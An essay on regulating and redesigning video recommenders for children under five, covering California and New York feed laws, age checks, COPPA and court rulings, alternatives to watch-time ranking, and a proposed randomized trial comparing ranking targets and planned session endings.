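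A site could therefore show every child in California the same list of videos, ranked by how long children in general watch each one. The law appears to allow this, because the list uses no information about the individual child beyond age. The list would be less tailored to each child, which should make children less inclined to keep watching, but the top videos would still be the ones children watch longest.

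Companies must also let parents limit the time a child spends on an addictive feed. The default is one hour a day, which parents can change. California's limit covers only personalized feeds, whereas the British advisory group chose one hour for all screen use at ages two to five. The limit may be the most useful part of the law for small children, because it works whatever the recommender optimizes.

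New York's law is similar. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), it covers platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. A service could stay below that share if people mostly searched for videos. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) adds that chronological feeds, and feeds from sources the user has chosen to follow, generally do not count as addictive. Neither state's rule, as described, covers a catalog of only professional programs that the service selects, because both definitions concern media that users create or share.

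In both states, parents can consent to turn the personalized feed back on for their child, but they can't choose what it maximizes. A parent who would accept a feed ranked by educational quality but refuse one ranked by watch time can only allow or refuse personalized feeds in general. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, complains in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* (2026) that New York is replacing parents. That complaint is hard to reconcile with a law that lets parents opt out of the restriction.

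### A three-year-old on her mother's account

Until 2027, California's restrictions cover only users whom a company knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, a company will need to know or reasonably determine that a user is an adult, or else get a parent's consent, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026). But suppose a mother opens a video app, signed in as herself, and hands her phone to her three-year-old daughter. The company can correctly determine that the mother is an adult, and her daughter then gets the adult feed. A more accurate check of the mother's age would not prevent this.

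The European Commission's rules on age checks have the same gap. The Commission rejects self-declared ages as too easy to fake, and suggests that adult-only platforms check users every time they visit. But this fails if the mother passes the check and then hands over the phone. The Commission also asks companies to give unregistered users the most protective settings, since any of them could be a child, so the three-year-old would be better protected on a television that nobody had signed in to than on a phone signed in to the mother's account.

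The company may have good evidence that a child is watching, such as 40 nursery rhymes in a row, which few adults would play for themselves. Under a rule quoted in the guidelines, platforms need not process additional personal data to find out whether someone is a minor (European Commission), but the nursery rhymes are already in the viewing history. None of the rules described here clearly requires a company to treat a session as a child's on that evidence alone. The Children's Code offers a simpler solution by letting a company that isn't sure of its users' ages apply the code's standards to everyone. The three-year-old is then covered whoever owns the account.

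### What the "made for kids" label removes

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires American companies to get verifiable parental consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York that it had broken this law. It then required creators to label whether each video is "made for kids", and began treating data from anyone who watches such a video as a child's. This also covers children who watch on a parent's phone.

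YouTube turns off comments and personalized advertising on labeled videos, but viewers on the main site can still press "like". Labeled videos also still appear in viewing histories, and they made up most of the videos in the toddlers' histories that Woods and colleagues collected. YouTube says it limits its use of data from labeled videos, but has not explained in detail what the recommender can still use.

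Toddlers never wrote comments or gave ratings, so the label is not the main reason that watch time matters so much for them. But it does remove one useful signal, comments from adults. A parent who finds a disturbing video can no longer warn other parents there, and the company can't learn from such warnings.

COPPA also lets a company use an identifier such as a cookie to personalize content without asking a parent, provided the company doesn't use it to build a profile of a particular child or to target advertising. It is unclear when a long viewing history becomes a profile. In its 2025 amendments, the FTC dropped a proposal to restrict push notifications that urge children to use a service more.

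The label also depends on creators applying it honestly. In September 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had failed to label some of its children's videos on YouTube. Parental consent has problems too. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, urged California to learn from the "known problems" with consent under COPPA before designing its own system (FPF (2026)).

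### Is a personalized feed free speech?

The First Amendment limits how far US states can regulate recommenders. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to allow or demote. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave.

*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on SB 976, places algorithms on a spectrum, from those that promote the platform's own message, which the First Amendment probably protects, to those that "reflect users' revealed preferences to them," which probably express nothing. The court left the feed restrictions in place, but held that a rule against showing minors a post's like count regulates speech by its content, and such rules are much harder to justify.

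Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, with evidence about how their own feeds work. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed restrictions. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" that shows users what they already seem to be interested in. The companies argued that their employees express something when they choose to maximize engagement. Davila replied that this choice carries no message about any video. A company recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the viewer will watch them, not because its executives think cats are good. He later refused to suspend the restrictions during the companies' appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. California filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October.

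The ruling thus treats revealed preference as a reason to allow regulation. A toddler's feed is a poor mirror of the child's preferences, because it reflects what holds the child's gaze as much as what the child wants. This doesn't undermine the ruling, since a feed that responds only to behavior expresses no opinion about the videos, even when that behavior is a poor guide to what the child wants. But YouTube told the court that it optimizes for long-term satisfaction, and it uses written quality principles to rank children's videos, so its feed does not respond to behavior alone.

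Calvert (2026) objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that the order harms the companies' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content "they seemingly enjoy". The usual reply is that SB 976 removes no videos, and minors can still search for them or get a parent's consent. A three-year-old can't search, but a caregiver can do it on her behalf and may pick better videos than the feed would show.

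In *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Stanciuc (2026) thinks the ruling gives other states a template. They could use it to restrict engagement-based feeds, but probably not to order a company to put better cartoons first. The more closely an algorithm follows human editorial judgments, the more likely American courts are to protect it as speech, and a state that made YouTube rank videos by the state's own idea of quality would be interfering with that kind of judgment.

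### Age checks and privacy

To restrict feeds for minors, a company has to work out which users are minors, which may mean checking every user's age. NetChoice (2025) argues that SB 976 will force companies to collect sensitive data from adults and children on a huge scale, putting families' privacy at risk.

The European Commission's answer is a "double-blind" check, in which the platform learns only that a user is old enough, and the company that verifies the age doesn't learn which platform asked. New York will require at least one method that doesn't involve a government ID. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) makes a more radical proposal. It wants companies to turn off the restricted features for all users until they ask for them, so that nobody would need an age check just to watch videos.

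EPIC's proposal is also the best of these for a child using her mother's account, because she gets the restricted version unless her mother has asked for the personalized one. If her mother has asked for it, the child gets the personalized version too. A company could solve that by letting the mother switch easily to a child's profile before she hands over the phone, without asking for the child's name or face.

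American courts have not broadly accepted privacy and speech objections to age checks. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an injunction against a separate California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). The law requires platforms to estimate children's ages. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that NetChoice, which challenged the law, had not shown that its case against this requirement would probably succeed. A challenge with better evidence could still succeed.

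### Lawsuits over addictive design

Regulators and families have also challenged engagement features directly. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites the finding in support of California's law.

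A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In June, YouTube settled another early case, brought by a minor (Dent, *YouTube settles early test case over social media harm to children*, 2026).

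Companies often defend themselves with Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta tried to use the law to stop a trial in which state attorneys general accuse the company of designing features that drive excessive use by children. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in August. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court did so because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued.

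These cases give companies a financial reason to reconsider autoplay and endless feeds, which could help small children too. But a family would find it hard to win one on behalf of a three-year-old. Unlike the young woman in Los Angeles, a toddler can't describe what the platforms have done to them. The most likely harm is a slightly smaller vocabulary or some lost sleep, which parents could seldom trace to a recommender rather than to screen time in general.

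## What could replace engagement as the target?

A company that stopped ranking young children's videos by watch time would still need a way to choose what a child sees next. It could use ratings from caregivers or experts, rank videos lower for features such as impossible events, or measure the development of children who watch them. Each of these options keeps the recommender but changes what it maximizes. The company could also limit the recommender's role by ending sessions at a planned point or offering every child the same small library.

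| Candidate | Measure | Source of the signal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregivers' ratings | Whether a parent would choose the video again | Parents, after a random sample of sessions | Titles that promise phonics; videos that keep children quiet |
| Experts' ratings | Score against written criteria | Trained coders, with a classifier to cover the rest of the catalog | Put the lesson only in the part that coders watch |
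| Feature penalties | Impossible events, cuts, flicker | Software | Swap cuts for fast zooms |
| Developmental outcomes | Language, sleep, attention | Testers, parents and sleep trackers | Drill the words on the test |
| Planned endings | Minutes or videos watched | The family, which sets the limit | Cliffhangers; generous default limits |
| Fixed library | Nothing about the child | Editors | Lobby or pay the editors |

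### Retention is a poor substitute

Companies have already partly replaced engagement as the target for adults, but mostly with retention, or whether people keep coming back. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests and training a model to predict the answers. When the model marks a video as a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules of thumb. In a test on more than 10 million users, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta counts the change as a success largely because retention improved.

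*Retentive Relevance*, by another Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), asks viewers how likely they are to return for more posts like the one they just saw. Its subtitle refers to "long-term user value", but the team validated the question by how well it predicts whether someone comes back the next day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also selects training signals that predict retention. It reports that people return sooner after longer sessions, by about 2.2 hours when the cutoff for a long session is five minutes, which for a two-year-old could mean a second session the same morning.

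Retention is a reasonable check on a service for adults, but not on one for toddlers, whose caregivers decide when they return.

### Caregivers' ratings

A company would collect caregivers' ratings by asking them a short question after a random sample of sessions, then train a model to predict the answer for every other video and family. Random sampling matters because parents who volunteer ratings probably have unusually strong feelings.

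Platforms can predict how adults will answer survey questions about individual items, though not very accurately. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform said its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be perfect. Answers also changed with the wording of the question, and it was hard to get people to choose anything below four on a five-point scale.

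Parents may also reward the wrong thing. A father who cooked while his daughter watched a video knows that it kept her quiet, so his rating may favor the same videos that watch time does. It would help to ask him later about something he could observe, such as how she behaved when the video ended or whether she acted out the story. For chatbots, *Position* proposes following up with users days or weeks later, using their answers at first only to evaluate the system, and training on them only after researchers have validated them. It would be sensible to use parents' answers in the same order.

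### Experts' ratings and feature penalties

Experts can judge things that a busy parent can't, such as whether a counting song explains counting. Raters would score several thousand videos against written criteria, with two raters per video so the company could measure how often they agree. Engineers would then train a classifier on the pictures, sound and words, and test it on channels that weren't in the training data.

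A platform seems to lose little by favoring quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos that its classifier marked as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A children's service can't count on its viewers to reward quality in this way, because toddlers don't tire of junk and leave as adults eventually do.

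Experts also disagree about which videos are good for young children. Fairplay's *Online Videos Checklist* (2021) tells parents of preschoolers to look for videos that tell a story and don't drill facts, letters or numbers. Woods and colleagues, who coded toddlers' viewing histories, gave credit for learning goals such as colors. A counting song could do well by one standard and badly by the other, so a company should publish the criteria it uses.

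Once someone has chosen which features to penalize, applying the penalties doesn't require anyone's opinion. Software can count cuts and measure flicker, though recognizing an impossible event is harder. The experiments support little or no penalty for pace and only a small one for fantastical events, whose average effects are modest and short-lived. A blanket penalty would also remove stories that children love. Applying the penalty only right before activities that need concentration would make more sense.

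Penalties on cuts and flicker are easy to evade because these features are only proxies for whatever tires a child. A maker can remove them and still produce an exhausting video. The penalties are better suited to filtering out extreme videos than to ranking the rest.

### Developmental outcomes

The most direct target would be the language, sleep and attention of the children who watch. These take months to change, and nobody can trace a change to a particular video watched months earlier. Researchers would have to randomly assign families to different mixes of videos and look for short-term measures that predict the later outcomes, such as that night's sleep or the amount of conversation at home.

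A stand-in is reliable only if the videos affect the later outcome through it. If some songs lead families to talk more, and that talk builds vocabulary, then conversation is a good stand-in. If engineers counted every sound the child made, a video that got toddlers to shout at the screen would score well without adding any conversation. The final tests can go wrong in a similar way. The survey of English two-year-olds used a list of 34 words, and a video maker who knew the list could drill only those words.

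The best evidence that better content improves outcomes comes from Christakis, Garrison and colleagues (2013), in *Modifying media content for preschool children*. They randomly assigned families with a child aged three to five to one of two programs. One helped parents replace violent shows with educational and prosocial ones (those that model behavior such as sharing) but didn't try to reduce total screen time. The other was about nutrition.

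According to the review *Effects of eHealth Interventions on 24-Hour Movement Behaviors Among Preschoolers*, the media program began with a home visit, followed by a year of mailings and phone calls. Some mailings included DVDs with clips of suggested shows. The review lists 617 families, and Christakis and colleagues report on 565, or 92%.

After six months, children in the media program were less aggressive and more prosocial than the others, and most of the difference remained at 12 months, according to The Hospitalist's *TV content affects children's behavior over time*. Seattle Children's, which ran the trial, reports that children in the program also had fewer sleep problems during the year, but this benefit faded within six months of the program's end.

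Parents knew which program they were in, which may have biased their reports, and the trial did not test a recommender. Still, it is good evidence that changing what small children watch can change their behavior for months, without reducing how long they watch.

### Planned endings and fixed libraries

An app can plan an end to viewing without anyone having to score the videos. *Apps for children should emphasize parent and child choice, researchers say* (University of Washington Information School, 2018) describes how Alexis Hiniker and colleagues tested this idea with an app called Coco's Videos. One version locked after a single video, another suggested a different activity, and a third autoplayed more videos. With autoplay, the preschoolers overwhelmingly stayed to watch, even though the app had prompted them to plan something else. Parents found autoplay frustrating.

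*Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*, from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, describes an app in which children build a playlist and plan an activity for afterward. When the playlist ends, the app reminds them of the activity. A four-year-old who decides to play two songs and then build a block tower has made a real choice, and autoplay makes that choice harder to stick to.

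However, a limit doesn't improve the videos a child sees before reaching it, and the child may simply move to another app. Makers could also end every video on a cliffhanger, so that children cry when they have to stop and parents give in.

A fixed library improves what children watch if editors choose well. They might pick 300 programs and show them in the same order to every child, which would require no viewing data. *Sesame Street* taught children with one program for everyone, so a service can be useful without personalization. But a small library will disappoint a child who loves diggers or speaks Urdu at home, unless the editors choose programs with those children in mind.

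The choice of videos matters more than the lack of personalization. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram showed some users a mostly chronological feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those users spent less time on the sites, but the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking used quality measures as well as predicted engagement, so dropping it also removed some protection.

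### Combining noisy signals

No single signal is good enough, so a company would probably want to combine several. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as something that nobody observes directly but affects everything a user does. Its method estimates the probability that a user values an item, given all of the user's behavior toward it.

The designer first picks an anchor, a strong form of feedback, and assumes what it means. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet. They then drew a network of which behaviors depend on which others. They could estimate how much evidence of value each behavior provides by comparing how often the anchor occurs with each one.

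A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work for toddlers. Suppose half of all videos are good for the child who watches them, and the anchor is a "not for my child" button. Parents press it for 4% of all videos and never for a good one, so they press it for 8% of the bad ones. Among videos that children ask for again the next day, parents press it for only 1%. At that rate, 1/8 of those videos are bad and 87.5% are good. Among videos that children watch to the end, parents press it for 3.6%, so only 55% are good. Finishing a video is therefore very weak evidence that it is good for the child.

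This calculation assumes that parents are equally likely to notice any bad video. If children finish most videos while their parents are out of the room, parents might press the button for only 1.6% of finished videos. The same arithmetic would then give an 80% chance that a finished video is good, only because parents weren't there to object.

Milli and colleagues had a similar problem. Twitter users often clicked on a tweet before deciding that they wanted to see less of its kind. When their model left this out, a click appeared to lower the probability that the user valued the tweet from 50% to 32%. When they included it, a click raised the probability to 65%, watching a video to 77%, and replying to 93%. A children's service would likewise need to account for whether an adult was present.

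These results look sensible, but Milli and colleagues did not check them against what users said they valued. They also warn that no formula can infer what people value from behavior alone if the platform gives them too few ways to express it. For toddlers, most of the missing feedback has to come from adults.

Many platforms use a simpler method, multiplying each predicted behavior by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) prove that, in their model, the weight that is best for users is proportional to a signal's faithfulness divided by its variance. Faithfulness is how much higher the signal is, on average, for the better of two items, and variance measures how noisy the prediction is.

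Suppose expert ratings have a faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4, on some common scale, while watch time has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives relative weights of 0.5 and 2. Watch time gets four times as much weight, even though it is much less faithful, because the company can predict it much more precisely. If watch time had no faithfulness for toddlers, its weight would be zero however much data the company had. Engineers therefore can't choose the weights sensibly without separate evidence of what is good for the children.

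Weights also affect what people make. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a thumbs-up, and its own research found that the weight on the angry reaction increased misinformation and toxic content. In the model, makers who game the weights don't hurt users, because their rivals game them equally and an item's value never changes. The assumption that value never changes is a poor one for children's videos, where the tricks that raise a video's score may themselves harm the child.

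### Five videos under four rules

Suppose a video service for a three-year-old has five videos. All the numbers here are invented. Caregivers and experts rate each video out of 10, and the combined rating is the average of the two. A rating of 5 means the video is as good for the child as whatever she would otherwise be doing. A video's estimated value is its combined rating minus 5, multiplied by the minutes she would watch.

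| Video | Watch time (minutes) | Caregiver rating | Expert rating | Combined rating | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise eggs | 26 | 4 | 2 | 3 | −52 |
| Dance-along | 14 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Fantastical cartoon | 11 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Picture-book reading | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Counting song | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Each target puts a different video first.

| Rank | By watch time | By caregiver rating | By expert rating |
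|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surprise eggs | Fantastical cartoon | Picture-book reading |
| 2 | Dance-along | Dance-along | Counting song |
| 3 | Fantastical cartoon | Counting song | Dance-along |
| 4 | Picture-book reading | Picture-book reading | Fantastical cartoon |
| 5 | Counting song | Surprise eggs | Surprise eggs |

Now suppose the service maximizes estimated value, with a cap of 30 minutes and no partial videos. It picks the dance-along, the picture-book reading and the counting song, which take 27 minutes and have a total value of 60.5. If the cap were an hour, it would add the cartoon and stop at 38 minutes, because the surprise eggs are worse for the child than playing.

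A cap helps much less if the service still maximizes watch time. With 30 minutes available, it would choose the surprise eggs and the counting song, which together run 29 minutes and have a total value of −44.5.

The result also depends on what else the child could do. If her grandmother is visiting and wants to play, the alternative might deserve a 7. Only the picture-book reading and the counting song would then be worth watching, and the session would last 13 minutes.

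### Why the top score is usually too high

The estimate of 60.5 is probably too high, because the videos with the best scores tend to be those whose errors raised their scores. Suppose 1,000 videos all deserve a 6, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about one point. The highest score will average about 9.2, entirely because of error. With only five videos, it would average about 7.2. The larger the catalog, the more a recommender's top choice depends on luck.

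Videos differ in quality, so a high score is still some evidence that a video is good. If errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of the distance between a video's score and the average is error. The combined ratings in the example average 6.3. Moving each one halfway toward that average leaves the same three videos as the best choice but cuts their total value from 60.5 to 47.8. A score based on two parents' ratings should move further than one based on 500, or obscure videos with lucky scores will fill the top of the list.

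One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its survey predictions and people's actual answers, so the predictions need a large correction. At that correlation, a video with a prediction three standard deviations above average would be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in the actual answers.

Video makers add to the problem by looking for errors to exploit. Once they discover that a classifier mistakes cheerful letters for teaching, they can profit by putting cheerful letters in videos that teach nothing. A company can limit this by having new coders rate the videos it recommends most, and by keeping at least one measure of quality out of the ranking so that makers have no reason to aim at it.

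### A better score or less to decide?

Parents cannot compare hundreds of videos, but a better score can work even for families with no time to choose. Even a weak estimate of value should do better than watch time when the two disagree. Besbes also found that, in theory, a platform can greatly improve users' welfare while losing very little engagement.

A score can fail badly, and the harder a company optimizes it, the more it selects for the score's errors. A half-hour limit on use works even if every score is wrong. Carroll and colleagues were similarly cautious about changes in users' tastes. They penalized recommenders for causing changes too different from ones the researchers already trusted, without trying to define a good change.

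Even an accurate score of a video's value can fail as a target if children won't watch the videos that score highest. In Anwar and colleagues' model, people choose by a weighted average of an option's enrichment, or real value, and its temptation. Suppose a child gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75. A picture-book reading with enrichment 8 and temptation 4 averages 5, while a surprise-egg video with enrichment 2 and temptation 9 averages 7.25. If the app shows both, the child picks the surprise-egg video. If the app removes that video, the child watches the reading instead, and the enrichment of what the child watches rises from 2 to 8.

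Suppose there are blocks on the floor, with enrichment 9 and temptation 3. They score 4.5, so the child will choose the picture-book reading over them, even though the blocks are slightly better for her. The best recommendation is therefore no video at all. Anwar and colleagues' recommender is designed to maximize the enrichment a person gets from whatever they end up doing, on the platform or off it. In simulations, it did better than ranking by ratings, clicks or enrichment alone, but the simulated users followed the model's own rules. For a small child, the model supports a short menu with nothing highly tempting on it.

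Few people change their settings, so if platforms leave the choice to parents, in practice whoever sets the default decides for many families. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users touch the ranking controls. They also quote an internal Meta document about an option to hide like counts on posts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% did so, but when it was on from the start, 35% left it on. Platforms would respect parents more by setting a protective default that parents can change in a few seconds than by offering a menu of controls that they never find.

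For children under five, a service should rely mainly on limits. It could screen its catalog, offer a few videos at a time, and stop at a point the family has chosen. Within those limits, it could rank videos by caregivers' and experts' ratings and give watch time no weight. If the ratings were useless, a child would still watch only half an hour of decent videos in a poor order, whereas without limits she might spend the afternoon watching bad videos that had scored well.

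### Standards for a role

Whoever sets the limits needs a better basis than the child's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are often the wrong target for AI systems in general. Preferences come from people's values and reasons, change over time, and can adapt to addictive surroundings. Asking what people would want if they were better informed corrects for ignorance, but it doesn't help when their values change, as a growing child's do.

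Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what a person wants, and doesn't manipulate their values or try to optimize their life. The researchers point out that companies already train chatbots partly this way, because the people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally enjoy it.

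A toddler's video service may be closest in role to a children's librarian. A good librarian suggests a few books, keeps some out of reach, listens to the parent, and closes the library on time. Nobody judges librarians by how long toddlers stay. A company could write similar standards for its service without claiming to know a toddler's true preferences.

Such standards are more useful for ruling things out, such as autoplay at bedtime, than for ranking what remains. They may be too vague to put five decent videos in order. Ranking requires a score, and training a system on people's judgments of good librarianship produces another noisy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scores for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh one value against another, and choosing between two cartoons is probably such a task.

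Roles can also reflect the prejudices of their time. Many librarians once kept comics off the shelves, and a committee today could be just as wrong about content about princesses or slime. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some social norms are oppressive, and say that society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance. For a children's service, that means including parents from different backgrounds in writing and revising the standards.

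The harder objection is that the service must assist two people, a father and his daughter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed this account for a system that helps one person, and they say it is far less obvious what it means to assist several people whose values conflict. The role of librarian doesn't determine how to weigh the father's need for time to cook against his daughter's interests, so he should decide, within limits that protect her.

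### A trial to compare targets

Technology companies constantly assign users at random to different versions of a ranking, but they usually measure clicks and retention. Researchers can use the same method to measure better outcomes. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments, with 102,314 and 150,000 job seekers, that compared algorithms for recommending jobs. The researchers used the results of the first experiment to design the second.

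A trial for small children should test better ranking and planned endings separately, because one changes what children watch and the other mainly changes how long. Families would fall at random into four groups:

| | Usual session | Planned ending, autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Ranking by caregivers' and experts' ratings | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of the ranking, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 would show the effect of the ending. The researchers should recruit families with a child aged two to four who already uses the service several times a week, and put siblings in the same group. They should include enough low-income families and enough families who speak other languages at home to see whether the results differ for them.

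A trial needs about 1,600 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If 8% of families dropped out, as in the Seattle trial, recruiting about 3,500 families in total would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually change adults' well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 children in each group, so a null result from the smaller trial would rule out large effects but not small ones.

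The changes should last a year, with tests at the start, at six months and at 12 months. A final round at 18 months would show whether any benefit fades, as the improvement in sleep did in Seattle. Testers who don't know which group a child is in would measure vocabulary and executive function. A wristband could track sleep, and a small recorder worn on a few agreed days could count conversational turns. Parents would report on the child's enjoyment, tantrums when the screen goes off, and their own stress. The researchers also need to measure screen time on every device, because a child whose app stops after 30 minutes may switch to the television.

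The recommenders in the trial must not learn from each other's groups. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a campaign meant to do social good made the platform more engaging because the recommender learned from the behavior the campaign caused. Researchers running the trial could freeze the ranking models for the year, or update each one only with data from its own group. Even then, the trial would not show how video makers respond, since a few thousand families are too few to change which videos are profitable.

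The trial would be ethical only if no group got a service more aggressive than the one its families already used. Parents would give informed permission, keep all their usual controls, and be able to leave the trial without losing access to the service. In every group, the session would end if the child pushed the tablet away. An independent board would review the results every few months and stop any version that was clearly doing harm. University researchers, not the company, would hold the recordings and test scores, and the company could not use them for advertising or block publication. When the trial ended, every family would be offered whichever version had worked best.
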